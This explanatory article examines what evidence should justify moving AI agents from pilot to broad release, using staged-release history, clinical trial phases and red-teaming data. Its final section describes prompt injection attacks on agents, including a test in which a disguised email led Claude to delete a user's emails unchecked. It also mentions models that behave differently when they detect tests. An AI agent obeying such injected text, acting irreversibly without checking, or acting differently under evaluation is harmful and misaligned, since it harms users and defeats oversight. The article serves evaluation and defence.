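# Evidence needed before an AI agent moves from pilot to broad public use

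## What a staged rollout is and where its standards of evidence come from

In a staged rollout, a developer releases a system to successively larger groups, or with successively wider permissions, and decides between steps whether to continue. For AI agents, this typically means that an agent has worked for a thousand users with no apparent problems in the logs, and a product team, a hospital board or a regulator must decide whether to allow its release to a million people. How well the thousand users' experience predicts what will happen with a million depends on who they were, what they let the agent do, how long they used it and whether anybody attacked it during that time.

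An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as browsing, sending messages or renewing a prescription, as well as answering questions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses much the same definition in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how its customers use agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition for its catalogue of 30 widely used products. It includes only products that can work with little oversight, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of their own, change things on a computer, and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. The looser definition is more useful for judging a rollout, because an agent that only renews prescriptions would fail the last of those tests but could still hurt someone.

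A person usually has to act on a chatbot's bad advice before it causes harm. Tools remove that check because, as Staufer and colleagues point out, an agent can cause harm directly. They found safety evaluations of the agent itself, as distinct from the underlying model, for only four of the 30 products they examined.

A pilot is a limited period of real use by real people, meant to inform a decision about wider use. Much of what companies call a pilot is really a soft launch, because no result could have changed the plan. A gate is a decision point between two stages, with the required evidence written down beforehand. A team that sets its standard after seeing the results can easily choose one that the results meet. Broad release comes after the last gate and means availability to the general public or to a whole served population, such as every patient of a health system.

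Each stage of a rollout increases the agent's exposure, meaning how much it can affect the world. Exposure depends on the number of users, the agent's permissions, its freedom from human approval and the stakes of its tasks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates an agent's action space (the tools, permissions and systems within its reach) from its autonomy (how independently it acts), and either can change without the other. An agent that drafts refunds for a clerk to approve has far less exposure than one that pays them out, even if both have the same users. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) say that the field has no standard way to measure degrees of autonomy, and warn that rules that ignore these differences will be too strict for some agents and too lax for others.

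Exposure can also rise without anyone deciding to raise it. By default, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, must approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with 750 used it in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often (in about 9% of turns, against 5% for beginners), so they had not simply stopped watching. Still, a six-week pilot made up of beginners tests the agent under closer supervision than it will get later.

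### GPT-2 and the changing meaning of "staged release"

The phrase "staged release" became familiar in AI through GPT-2, a language model that could not take actions. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that a model learns in training). OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited concern about malicious uses, including misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam. The company instead published a version with 124 million parameters, then versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

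OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages so that people would have time to examine each model, discuss what it might do to society and look at the effects of one release before the next. It gave the larger models early to partners who studied misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text. Staging could delay access for only so long, because by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had already replicated GPT-2.

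It is doubtful that OpenAI set conditions for moving from one step to the next. In its August announcement, it said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could change its plan to release the full model, but it did not say how bad either would have to be. OpenAI released the full model in November. It explained that, although others had released larger models by then, it had kept to its original plan to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. This explanation suggests that OpenAI was completing a schedule more than checking whether a condition had been met.

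The November evidence has a second weakness, which recurs in rollouts of every kind. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. OpenAI took the small gap between the two largest as a reason to release the full model. But OpenAI had itself released the 774-million version only three months earlier, and it called the full model's increase over the 355-million version, released in May, significant. If each stage has to be only a little riskier than the one before, the total increase in risk can become large without anyone assessing it.

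Publishing weights is also irreversible, because a developer cannot recall what others have downloaded. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the first step (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*). Solaiman treats staged release as one of six levels of access from fully closed to fully open. She notes that the time between stages has no standard length, though serious research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

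With GPT-3, the next model in the series, OpenAI kept the weights private and let people use the model through an application programming interface (API), through which outside software sends requests to the company's servers. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, explains that this approach appeals to developers because they can set rules, watch how people use the model and cut off those who break the rules. Developers could now stage a rollout by group of people or by function instead of by model size.

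The term "staged release" has come to cover several practices. The LessWrong post *Staged release* notes that it has no precise definition for models behind an API, where it may mean releasing a weaker version first, admitting a few users first, or holding back some functions such as plugins. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) used it for a progression from published papers to an API to the weights. Companies now also apply it to previews and waiting lists, and the European Union's code of practice for advanced models, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists "staging the access" as an example of a safety measure. For agents, the most informative version is probably phased permissions, in which an agent is allowed to read before it is allowed to write, and to propose actions before it is allowed to take them.

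The LessWrong post argues that staging adds little if a company tests its models well, leaves a margin for error and monitors for misuse, especially when each new model is only slightly more capable than the last. The post concedes that no company seemed to be doing all those things well. It is also about misuse by outsiders, whereas an agent's own mistakes depend on users, records and workplaces that a developer cannot fully reproduce in advance. Giving an old model a new permission, such as sending an email instead of drafting it, creates a new risk however modest the model's capabilities, so the case for staging agents does not depend on large jumps in capability between models.

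### Three traditions of evidence

The AI field has not settled what should justify each step of a rollout. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) leaves open whether the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, suits a technology that changes so fast. Health care has been deciding for much longer whether something that worked for a few hundred people should go to everyone, and it has developed separate methods for different parts of that question.

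Phased clinical trials test whether a treatment is safe and whether it works. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020) describe the sequence, which starts with laboratory and animal work. Phase 1 looks for the right dose and for toxic effects, phase 2 looks for early signs of benefit and for side effects, and phase 3 tests benefit and harm in a large trial. Once the drug is on sale, phase 4 surveillance looks for unexpected harms. So only a few people take the drug while little is known about it. Park and colleagues adapt these phases to medical AI, but they note that the analogy is imperfect because the effect of an AI tool depends on what its users notice, understand and then do, so nobody can assess the tool apart from them. The effect of an agent that acts alone depends less on its users, but someone still sets its task and permissions.

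Implementation science studies whether something that works in a trial will work in everyday use. Eccles and Mittman (2006), in *Welcome to Implementation Science*, defined the field as the study of methods for getting proven practices into routine use. Its researchers mostly take a treatment's benefit as given and study what helps or hinders its uptake: staff habits, how a clinic is organised, and whether people keep to the procedure or adapt it. They start from the premise that the move into routine practice "is not spontaneous", as *An introduction to implementation science for the non-specialist* puts it. Programmers use "implementing" to mean building, and *Artificial Intelligence Implementation in Healthcare* warns that this difference causes misunderstandings between the two fields. Good medical practices also tend to spread too slowly, whereas people may take up an agent within days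 and use it for jobs its makers never tested. Implementation researchers' measures of whether people use a thing as intended are therefore at least as relevant to agents as their measures of whether people use it at all.

The third tradition, health technology assessment (HTA), evaluates whether a technology is worth having. It developed in the United States and Europe in the 1970s and 1980s, according to *Health Technology Assessment in Osteoporosis*, and many governments now run agencies for it. Assessors examine whether a technology works, for whom, how well, at what cost, and how it compares with what is already in use. *Connecting minds and catalyzing collaboration* quotes the definition that the field's main associations agreed in 2020, which describes HTA as using explicit methods to determine a technology's value at different points in its life. Value covers ethical, legal and organisational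 effects as well as health and money. An agent could pass every safety test and please its users but still fail such an assessment if a reminder letter did the same job for less money. Assessment can also begin before a product is finished. Støme (2025), in *Defining early health technology assessment*, presents a consensus definition of early HTA, which estimates the potential value of a technology that may exist only as a concept, so that developers can decide whether further research or investment makes sense.

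### Two kinds of safety evidence

Most of what a decision-maker knows about an agent's safety comes either from people trying to break it or from watching people use it. OpenAI had both kinds of evidence for GPT-2. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained the model further on four extremist ideologies and showed that it could then produce propaganda for them. OpenAI monitored the versions already public and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but added that it could not be aware of every threat. These findings are compatible, because a determined person could be able to misuse the model even if no one had visibly done so.

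Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means trying to break the system. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve their aim. This rate can make a system look more dangerous than it is. If 30 in 100 attacks succeed, that doesn't mean 30 in 100 users will be harmed, because the harm depends on how many attackers there are and how skilled they are. The rate can also make a system look safer than it is, because testers try only the attacks they think of in the time they have. A newer problem is that some models can tell a test from real use and behave differently in it, a finding of the 2026 International AI Safety Report that AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* relays. A good result may then show only how the model behaves in tests.

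Observational pilot data are records of what happened during a pilot, with no randomly assigned comparison group. Their great strength is that they come from real use. Their first weakness is that small pilots can easily miss rare harms. If an agent seriously harms one user in 10,000, a pilot with 1,000 users has about a 90% chance of recording no such harm, but a release to a million users will produce about 100 cases. The small pilot's records would therefore probably show no serious harm whether it tested this agent or a safe one.

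Without a comparison group, a pilot cannot show what effect the agent had. If 50 patients miss a refill, the records don't show whether 20 or 90 would have missed it without the agent. Pilot users are also not a representative sample of the public. They are often volunteers, who are keener and more careful than the people who come later, and attackers have little reason to target a small pilot. The developer can bias the sample further by choosing who takes part. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access, partly so that outside auditors need not fear losing access after an unflattering report.

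Averages can hide the cases that matter, even in a very large sample. Anthropic used its own model to classify 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions that agents take through its API. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. That 0.8% still amounts to about 8,000 such actions, and the company acknowledges that its overall figures can obscure the riskiest deployments.

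## Dividing the rollout into stages

A pilot produces evidence about one version of an agent, used by particular people for particular tasks. Unless the team records these details, nobody can tell later whether the evidence applies to the product released to the public. Before anyone uses the agent, the team should therefore write down the exact system under test, its intended users and tasks, the harms it might cause, and the claim each stage has to establish.

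### The system under test

An agent is much more than a model. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists eight components, including instructions, memory, tools, and controls such as access limits and human approval. *Implementation frameworks for end-to-end clinical AI* (van der Vegt, Scott and colleagues, 2023) also includes the interface and the clinical workflow as parts of a hospital AI system. For most agents, a usable record would name the model version, the instructions, the tools and their permissions, the safeguards, and the interface through which people reach the agent. The interface matters because a company's own app often adds instructions and filters that are absent when outside software calls the same model directly.

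A public dispute over this difference arose shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search services, using questions taken verbatim from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Its founder's report, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), found that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. On voting questions, Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

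According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's story on the findings, Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, because the researchers had done part of their work through the developer interface (the API). The nonprofit replied that a separate internal check had found Claude's API and web answers comparable.

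Both statements could be true, since a missing safeguard need not affect an answer about a registration deadline. How much the nonprofit's reply settles depends on how many answers it checked. If it had checked 200 from each interface and found a third of them wrong on both, the true error rates could still differ by about nine percentage points. Even then, the web version would be wrong about a quarter of the time. Anthropic also said it had recently changed the default instructions on Claude's website to improve responses to requests for voting advice. Such changes do not affect software that uses the API, so even a sound comparison can soon be out of date.

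The organisers of an earlier voting test warned that developer interfaces do not always give the same answers as the web versions (Los Angeles Times, *AI doesn’t have all the answers*, 2024). The simplest remedy is to test through the interface the public will use. If that is too slow, the team can run a sample of tasks through both interfaces and publish the differences. For an agent, the comparison should cover actions as well as answers, because the two versions may have different tools or ask for approval at different points.

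The record also has to be updated when the product changes, because even a reworded instruction can change when an agent asks for permission. Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*, propose that any change to a model, prompt, knowledge base or set of rules should create a new version, and that developers should identify what depends on it before they release it.

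### Users, harms and claims

Before a drug trial begins, researchers write a protocol that sets out who may take part, how many people the trial needs, how long it will last, what dose participants will get, whether there is a control group, and how the researchers will analyse the data. A team can copy most of this for an agent, but it should describe the users more closely than product plans usually do. In the voting test, 32% of Spanish-language questions produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. If a plan described the intended users only as "voters", a team could test the agent only in English and apply the results to Spanish speakers too.

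The list of harms should rank severity and reversibility separately. If an email assistant declines the wrong meeting, the harm is small and an apology can usually repair it, but if it sends salary details to the wrong colleague, the harm is serious and nobody can undo it. Reversibility may also have a time limit. A user can restore a hospital letter that the assistant has archived, but this helps only if the user notices before the appointment. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of AI that guides gallbladder surgery, calls for stronger evidence the closer an AI's output comes to an irreversible surgical action, and this rule suits agents well.

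Each stage then needs a claim that its evidence could refute, such as "Staff notice at least 95 of 100 errors that we plant in their drafts." The team can see from it what to measure, and the results could easily prove it false. A claim like "The assistant is ready for wider use" is too vague to refute.

### Drug phases and their AI counterparts

Drug trials have the best-known sequence of claims. *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research from the US Food and Drug Administration, gives the usual size of each phase and the share of drugs that move on from it: about 70% after phase 1, 33% after phase 2 and 25–30% after phase 3. At these rates, only about six or seven in every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get past phase 3, so drug developers have to plan for failure at every phase.

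Two schemes adapt the phases to medical AI. Park and colleagues published the first in 2020. The second, by You, Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues, appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025 and is for hospitals that want to deploy tools they have built or bought. *Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials* (Anbil and Khot, 2026) describes the second scheme's four phases in detail.

| Phase | Drugs | Medical AI, 2020 scheme | Medical AI, 2025 framework |
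|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A few people take the drug briefly, often in tiny doses, with no expectation of benefit | Developers study users' needs, check the data and build the algorithm | No such phase |
| 1 | 20–100 people; researchers look for a tolerable dose and short-term side effects | Developers set decision thresholds and test usability in simulated cases | The tool runs on old records, or on live cases without clinicians seeing its output |
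| 2 | Up to several hundred patients; researchers gather more safety data | Intended users try the tool in a medical setting | The tool runs on live data, usually in the background, with limited visibility to staff |
| 3 | 300–3,000 patients; researchers test for benefit and look for rarer harms | A trial compares users who have the tool with users who do not | Several clinical settings use the tool, and evaluators compare it with current care |
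| 4 | Several thousand patients, after approval | Evaluators watch for declining performance and unexpected harm | The hospital monitors the tool, and recalibrates or removes it if necessary |

The later phases of the two AI schemes are similar. Both require a comparison with ordinary care before a tool becomes routine, and continued monitoring afterwards. In both, good predictions on stored data are only a starting point.

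The 2020 scheme and the 2025 framework differ over when people start to act on the tool's output. In the 2020 scheme, intended users work with the tool in phase 2, while in the 2025 framework it typically runs in the background during that phase until evaluators have vetted its performance. A vendor that says its tool "passed phase 2" could therefore mean that clinicians used it successfully, or that none of them ever saw its output. Van der Vegt and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by naming most of their stages after the kind of study. Their stages are, in order, definition, retrospective study, silent study, small trial and large trial.

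Even "phase 0" has two meanings. For drugs, it usually refers to the studies described in FDA's *Exploratory IND Studies* (2006), in which people take the drug, but Park and colleagues use it for design and laboratory work. Their scheme starts earlier because it is for people still building a tool. The 2025 framework starts with an existing tool and considers fairness and cost in its first phases, so that hospitals don't keep repeating pilots they could never afford to expand.

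The order in the 2025 framework seems safer when an agent will act alone, because evaluators see its unaided errors before they affect anyone. Park and colleagues' scheme, which involves users earlier, is more useful when a person will approve each action, because that person is one of the safeguards under test. Neither scheme has a phase for attacking the tool, so a team that copies either one has to add it.

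### What counts as a dose

For an agent, the nearest equivalent of a drug's dose is exposure, which has four parts: users, permissions, freedom from human approval, and stakes. Unlike a dose in milligrams, exposure cannot be reduced to one number. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about laboratory agents. It contrasts a system that plans new experiments but needs a person to move the samples with one that runs an instrument day and night but follows a fixed procedure. It is hard to say which has the higher "autonomy level".

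Each part can increase in steps. Permissions can expand from a sandbox (a closed test environment) to an organisation's own systems and then to outside services, and within each from reading to writing. IMDA describes four degrees of human involvement: a person approves every action, approves significant steps, approves only critical steps, or watches without approving anything. The number of users is easy to count, but stakes are harder to measure. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* gives some useful factors from IMDA's guidance, such as how much error the field tolerates and whether the agent handles sensitive data.

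A failure is easier to trace if each stage increases either the agent's autonomy or its number of users, but not both. Suppose 200 people use an email assistant that writes 10,000 drafts a week, and one draft in 1,000 would disclose something private to the wrong person. If users must approve each draft and they catch nine of the 10 harmful ones, one goes out each week. Removing approval would raise that number to 10, as would keeping approval and expanding to 2,000 similar users. Removing approval and expanding at the same time would raise it to 100.

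If the team changed the approval rule and added new users at the same time, then counted 300 disclosures, it would know that its estimate was wrong but not why. The new users might have messier address books, or the original users might have been catching more errors than anyone had recorded. If the team changed only the approval rule, it could roughly compare results for the same people and mailboxes before and after the change.

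Making one change at a time takes longer, and it can miss failures that appear only when two changes combine. A team could instead randomly assign users to four groups, with the old or new permissions and with or without approval, and measure both effects together. But one group would then have the new permissions without approval, the riskiest combination, from the start. If the agent can take irreversible actions, making one change at a time is probably worth the delay.

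### An example ladder for an email and calendar assistant

Several published frameworks increase an agent's permissions and independence in stages. *CAGE-1* (2026), written for companies that use agents, has five levels: a sandbox, retrieving and summarising information, preparing actions for approval, limited independent action, and approved workflows under continuous monitoring. These levels do not specify how many people use the agent. The example below also covers the number of users and the stakes. It starts after tests on invented mailboxes, and its user numbers are only illustrative.

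| Stage | Users | What the assistant may do | What has changed | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 staff | Search and summarise ordinary work mail and calendars | Starting point | Missed or invented deadlines stay below the limit when reviewers check summaries against the original messages; testers cannot make the assistant reveal one user's mail to another |
| 2 | The same 50 staff | Also draft emails and propose meetings, with approval for each | Permissions | Staff catch planted errors; reviewers find few errors in approved drafts; hostile emails rarely alter a draft |
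| 3 | 2,000 public volunteers | The same | Number of users | Results hold across languages and types of user; people still read drafts before approving them; attacks on a test copy without approval stay below the limit |
| 4 | The same 2,000 | Also answer routine meeting requests without approval | Freedom from approval | Recipients report few wrong replies; users can correct mistakes; the team detects a planted fault and halts the agent within its target time |
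| 5 | The same 2,000 | Also send ordinary emails without approval | Stakes of unsupervised tasks | Harmful messages stay below the limit; new attack tests succeed no more often than before; users do better than a comparison group |
| 6 | The general public, in growing groups | The same | Number of users | Monitoring continues, with written conditions for a pause |

"Read-only" in stage 1 should also exclude opening web links, because a request to an outside site can carry information out of the mailbox. In stage 6, the agent would still need approval for payments, password resets and permanent deletions. In medicine, the final stage would probably allow less autonomy. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) rejects full autonomy even for systems with a good record, and allows only limited action in defined uses under continued supervision.

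The team has to set each "limit" in the table before that stage begins. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) requires passed tests, active monitoring, and procedures for incidents and rollback (returning to an earlier version) before deployment. These conditions are sensible, but the team still has to decide which score counts as a pass, and it should decide in advance what happens after a failure. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review of AI in hospital work, proposes three options (expand, revise or stop), which are more useful than a choice between expanding now and expanding later.

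Stages 2 and 3 can provide good evidence about unsupervised sending if the team keeps each original draft. When a user corrects an error in a draft, the original shows what an unsupervised assistant would have sent. But users miss some errors, so independent reviewers need to check a sample of the drafts that users approved unchanged. IMDA recommends monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. If volunteers approve nearly every long email within two seconds, their approval is weak evidence that the emails are good.

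The most important gate is between stages 3 and 4, where the assistant first acts without approval. Attackers may ignore 2,000 volunteers for months, so the pilot's records mostly show how often the assistant makes mistakes when no one is attacking it. If the pilot looks clean but one test attack in five succeeds with approval switched off, the team should stay at stage 3, because people checked each message during the pilot and stage 4 begins to remove that check.

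Stage 3 is supposed to change only the number of users, but it will also raise the stakes, because members of the public will bring medical, legal and financial messages that staff kept out of their work mail. The team could block those categories at first, though its filter will miss some of these messages. Some rollouts need fewer than six stages. Utah set three for its pilot of AI prescription renewals.

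### Where the drug analogy fails

Several clinical trial rules apply to agents with little change. The team should write its protocol first, begin with few people, compare the product with what people would otherwise use, and report serious harms during the trial. Someone outside the product team should be able to stop it. The FDA can put a clinical hold on a drug study if participants face unreasonable risk, the investigators are unqualified, the materials for volunteers are misleading, or the application lacks enough information about the risks. Any of these would be a good reason to stop an agent pilot. Park and colleagues add that developers ideally should not evaluate their own tools, especially in the later phases. All six worked for IBM, so this advice comes from within the industry.

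Other rules need more adjustment. A drug's formula should stay the same throughout a phase 3 trial, whereas a developer may update an agent every week. Freezing the agent for the whole trial ensures that all the evidence concerns one version, but it leaves known faults unfixed. A workable compromise is to freeze the agent within a stage except for urgent fixes, log each fix as a new version, and repeat the tests that the fix could affect. Park and colleagues warn that changes in an adaptive system may require evaluators to revisit several phases at once, so a large update could send an agent back more than one stage.

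Drugs also don't face attackers in the way agents do. The closest medical parallel is probably antibiotic resistance, which Park and colleagues mention as a reason to re-evaluate AI over time. Resistance usually spreads over years, while people can share a working attack on an agent within hours. The failure rate measured in a pilot may therefore become inaccurate the day someone publishes a new attack, even if the agent and its users haven't changed.

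Patients' reactions to a drug are also largely independent of each other. If a drug harms one patient in 1,000, the cases appear gradually and doctors have some chance of noticing the first few. A faulty update to an agent, by contrast, can affect every user at once. For this kind of fault, 2,000 users of one version are closer to a single test than to 2,000 independent ones. Each update, like the original release, therefore has to start with a small group of users.

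Developers have one large advantage over drug makers, because they can often withdraw an agent in minutes. This limits future harm but does not undo what the agent has already done. Suppose a million people each send two emails a day through the assistant, and a fault spoils 1% of them. If the team takes three hours to notice, about 2,500 bad emails will already have gone out. Stage 4 in the example therefore tests both how quickly the team detects a planted fault and how quickly it can halt the agent.

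An AI agent can be withdrawn quickly, which is a good argument for stages shorter than the one to four years of a phase 3 trial. The agent would probably be obsolete by the end of a trial that long. Fast withdrawal is a weaker argument when harms develop slowly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, calls for real-world trials of AI's effects on mental health, with a "cautious, graduated rollout, as in clinical trials". IMDA raises the related risk that workers who rely on agents will lose their own skills. A six-week pilot could not detect either effect, so a team that wants short stages should keep following some of its early users long after the agent has moved to the next stage.

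## Attacking the agent before users have it

An agent that reads email or browses the web takes in text from strangers, and some of them will try to control it through prompt injection. They hide instructions in content the agent will read, hoping it will follow them instead of its user's. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, which announced a browser extension that lets Claude read pages, click buttons and fill in forms, includes an example from the company's own tests. An email that looked like a notice from the user's employer asked for the mailbox to be cleared out, and Claude deleted the user's emails without checking first.

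Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection because their instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page all reach the model as ordinary language. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) explains that nothing reliably marks the boundary between instructions and data. A jailbreak is an attack by the user, who tries to talk the model out of its rules, but the user is usually the victim of a prompt injection and may never see the hostile text. Choosing trustworthy people for a pilot therefore does little to prevent prompt injection.

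### How an adversarial test works

Testers start by writing threat scenarios that specify who the attacker is, how they can reach the agent and what they want. For an email assistant, the attacker might be an outsider who can only send emails and wants the user's salary details. The testers then write several test cases for each scenario, each with its own mailbox, request and hostile message. They also need a scoring rule before they begin, or they will argue over whether a half-finished action counts as a successful attack.

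*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test with a strict rule for what counts as a successful attack. In each of 100 scenarios, the agent had tools from two unrelated fields, such as tutoring and health tracking. The user's task needed only one field, and the attacker's goal was a specific action in the other. The attack succeeded only if the agent took that action with almost exactly the right details. The researchers deliberately chose mostly harmless actions, because a model may refuse to leak a password because that is harmful, yet still follow strangers' instructions in general. A test with only harmful goals would miss this.

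The attacker should also be able to adapt. Many tests use a fixed list of known attacks, whereas real attackers change their approach when something fails. Kurakin and colleagues recount that in 2025 adaptive attackers broke 12 defences, raising attack success from nearly 0% to over 90%. In their own test, 16 AI agents shared notes as they searched for an attack that worked, with up to 320 tries per scenario. The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in every scenario when three weaker models ran the attack with 150 tries. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked itself, it resisted in 87% of scenarios at 150 tries and in 66% at 320. The researchers had switched off Google's defences outside the model, so these figures do not describe the product that customers use. But they do show that a good score can become a poor guide to a model's robustness as attackers improve.

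A success rate is also hard to interpret without the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that, without safeguards, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the 200-attempt rate was still 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, nearly all the attacks would have succeeded within 30 attempts, so some situations in the test must have been much harder to exploit than others. In a restricted coding environment, no attack on the same model succeeded in 200 attempts. Decision-makers therefore need success rates broken down by number of attempts, environment and safeguards.

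After fixing a weakness, testers should repeat the old attacks to check the fix, then try new ones to see whether it works more widely. Some test cases should be kept out of training. Anthropic had professional red-teamers attack Claude Opus 4.8 in 129 held-out web environments, according to VentureBeat. Testers should also repeat some ordinary tasks to check that the agent still does them, because an agent that refuses to open any email will have an attack success rate of zero.

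Where possible, a fix should not depend on the model's judgement. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, a 2026 test of nine defence set-ups, an adaptive attacker eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each response before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter works best when developers can specify exactly what must not leak. A filter that recognises an email the user would not have wanted to send is much harder to write.

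### The rollout of Claude in Chrome

Claude's Chrome extension is a useful case because Anthropic published attack results at several points in its rollout. The *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* list the 2025 dates, and *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* covers the step before general availability in 2026.

| Date | Who had access | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 subscribers to Max, a paid plan | First preview |
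| 16 September 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers | Longer tasks, which continue when the user switches tabs |
| 29 September 2025 | Everyone left on the Max waiting list | A new default model; work across several tabs |
| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers, in beta | Scheduled tasks; users can approve a whole plan at once |
| 18 December 2025 | All paid plans, in beta | Recorded workflows; site controls for administrators |
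| August 2026 | All paid plans, as before | A new side panel with fewer requests for approval, on Max and Team plans first |
| Soon afterwards | All paid plans, general availability | Claude approves actions that it judges safe, unless the user switches this off |

Anthropic gave user numbers only for the first two steps. In 2025 it usually added users and abilities on the same day, which would have made any new failure harder to trace. But every paid plan had already had access since December, so the main change at general availability was that the agent could do more without approval.

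Before the preview, Anthropic tested 123 cases in 29 scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, such as invisible form fields, the safeguards cut the rate from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic did not say how many attempts that set contained, so the zero is hard to interpret. The 11.2% is also imprecise. If each case ran once, the true rate for attacks of this kind could plausibly be between about 6% and 18%.

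The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in his own post titled *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and said he had trouble seeing how releasing such agents could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. He noted that Anthropic had run the tests in an autonomous mode it did not recommend, and that by default the extension asked users before high-risk actions. But he didn't think it reasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about these risks. He also called Anthropic's approach the most open-eyed he had seen.

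Anthropic agreed that the extension was not ready for everyone. It argued for a pilot, saying that internal tests could not reproduce what people ask for, which sites they visit and how hostile content appears in practice. It wanted real examples to train its models and its classifiers (separate programs that flag suspicious content). It added that the work was urgent because other companies' browser agents were already appearing.

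These are good reasons to observe real use, but Anthropic had also made its pilot safer than later use would be. It asked for testers without sensitive set-ups, blocked financial sites and recommended starting with trusted sites. These precautions were sensible, but they made pilot users less likely to encounter the attacks Anthropic wanted to learn about.

The company said it wanted to get the attack rates "much closer to zero" before wider release, but it named no figure. Three weeks later it increased the number of users tenfold. The release notes for the two September expansions list new features but no attack results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the extension had met a set standard for release.

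Anthropic published new results with the November expansion. It had built an adaptive attacker that combined known techniques and given it 100 attempts in each test environment. With the old safeguards, the attacker succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.6% against the newer Claude Opus 4.5. Improved safeguards cut those rates to 2.0% and 1.4%, so most of the improvement came from the safeguards rather than the better model. Anthropic said that even 1% "still represents meaningful risk".

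By general availability, newer models had done so well on Anthropic's original test that the company retired it. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports results from a harder test, with stronger attacks supplied by professional red-teamers. Without safeguards, 17.6% of the attacks that Opus 4.5 encountered succeeded, and with the best safeguards from November 2025, 16.7% still did. Those safeguards had stopped more than four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in the old test, but only about one in 20 in the new one. Anthropic had also changed the model's settings and the grading, so the old test's 1.4% and the new test's 16.7% are not strictly comparable, but stronger attacks are probably the main reason for the difference. Subscribers had been using a product that was much easier to attack than its published score suggested.

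The newer models did far better. With current safeguards, no attack in the harder test succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

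These scores may still not last, given what happened to November's. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that such attacks are not a problem developers "solve" and move on from. In *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Anthropic tells users that the risk is not zero and advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts or handle medical information. Yet the agent can now access financial sites, which Anthropic blocked in the pilot, if the user gives permission.

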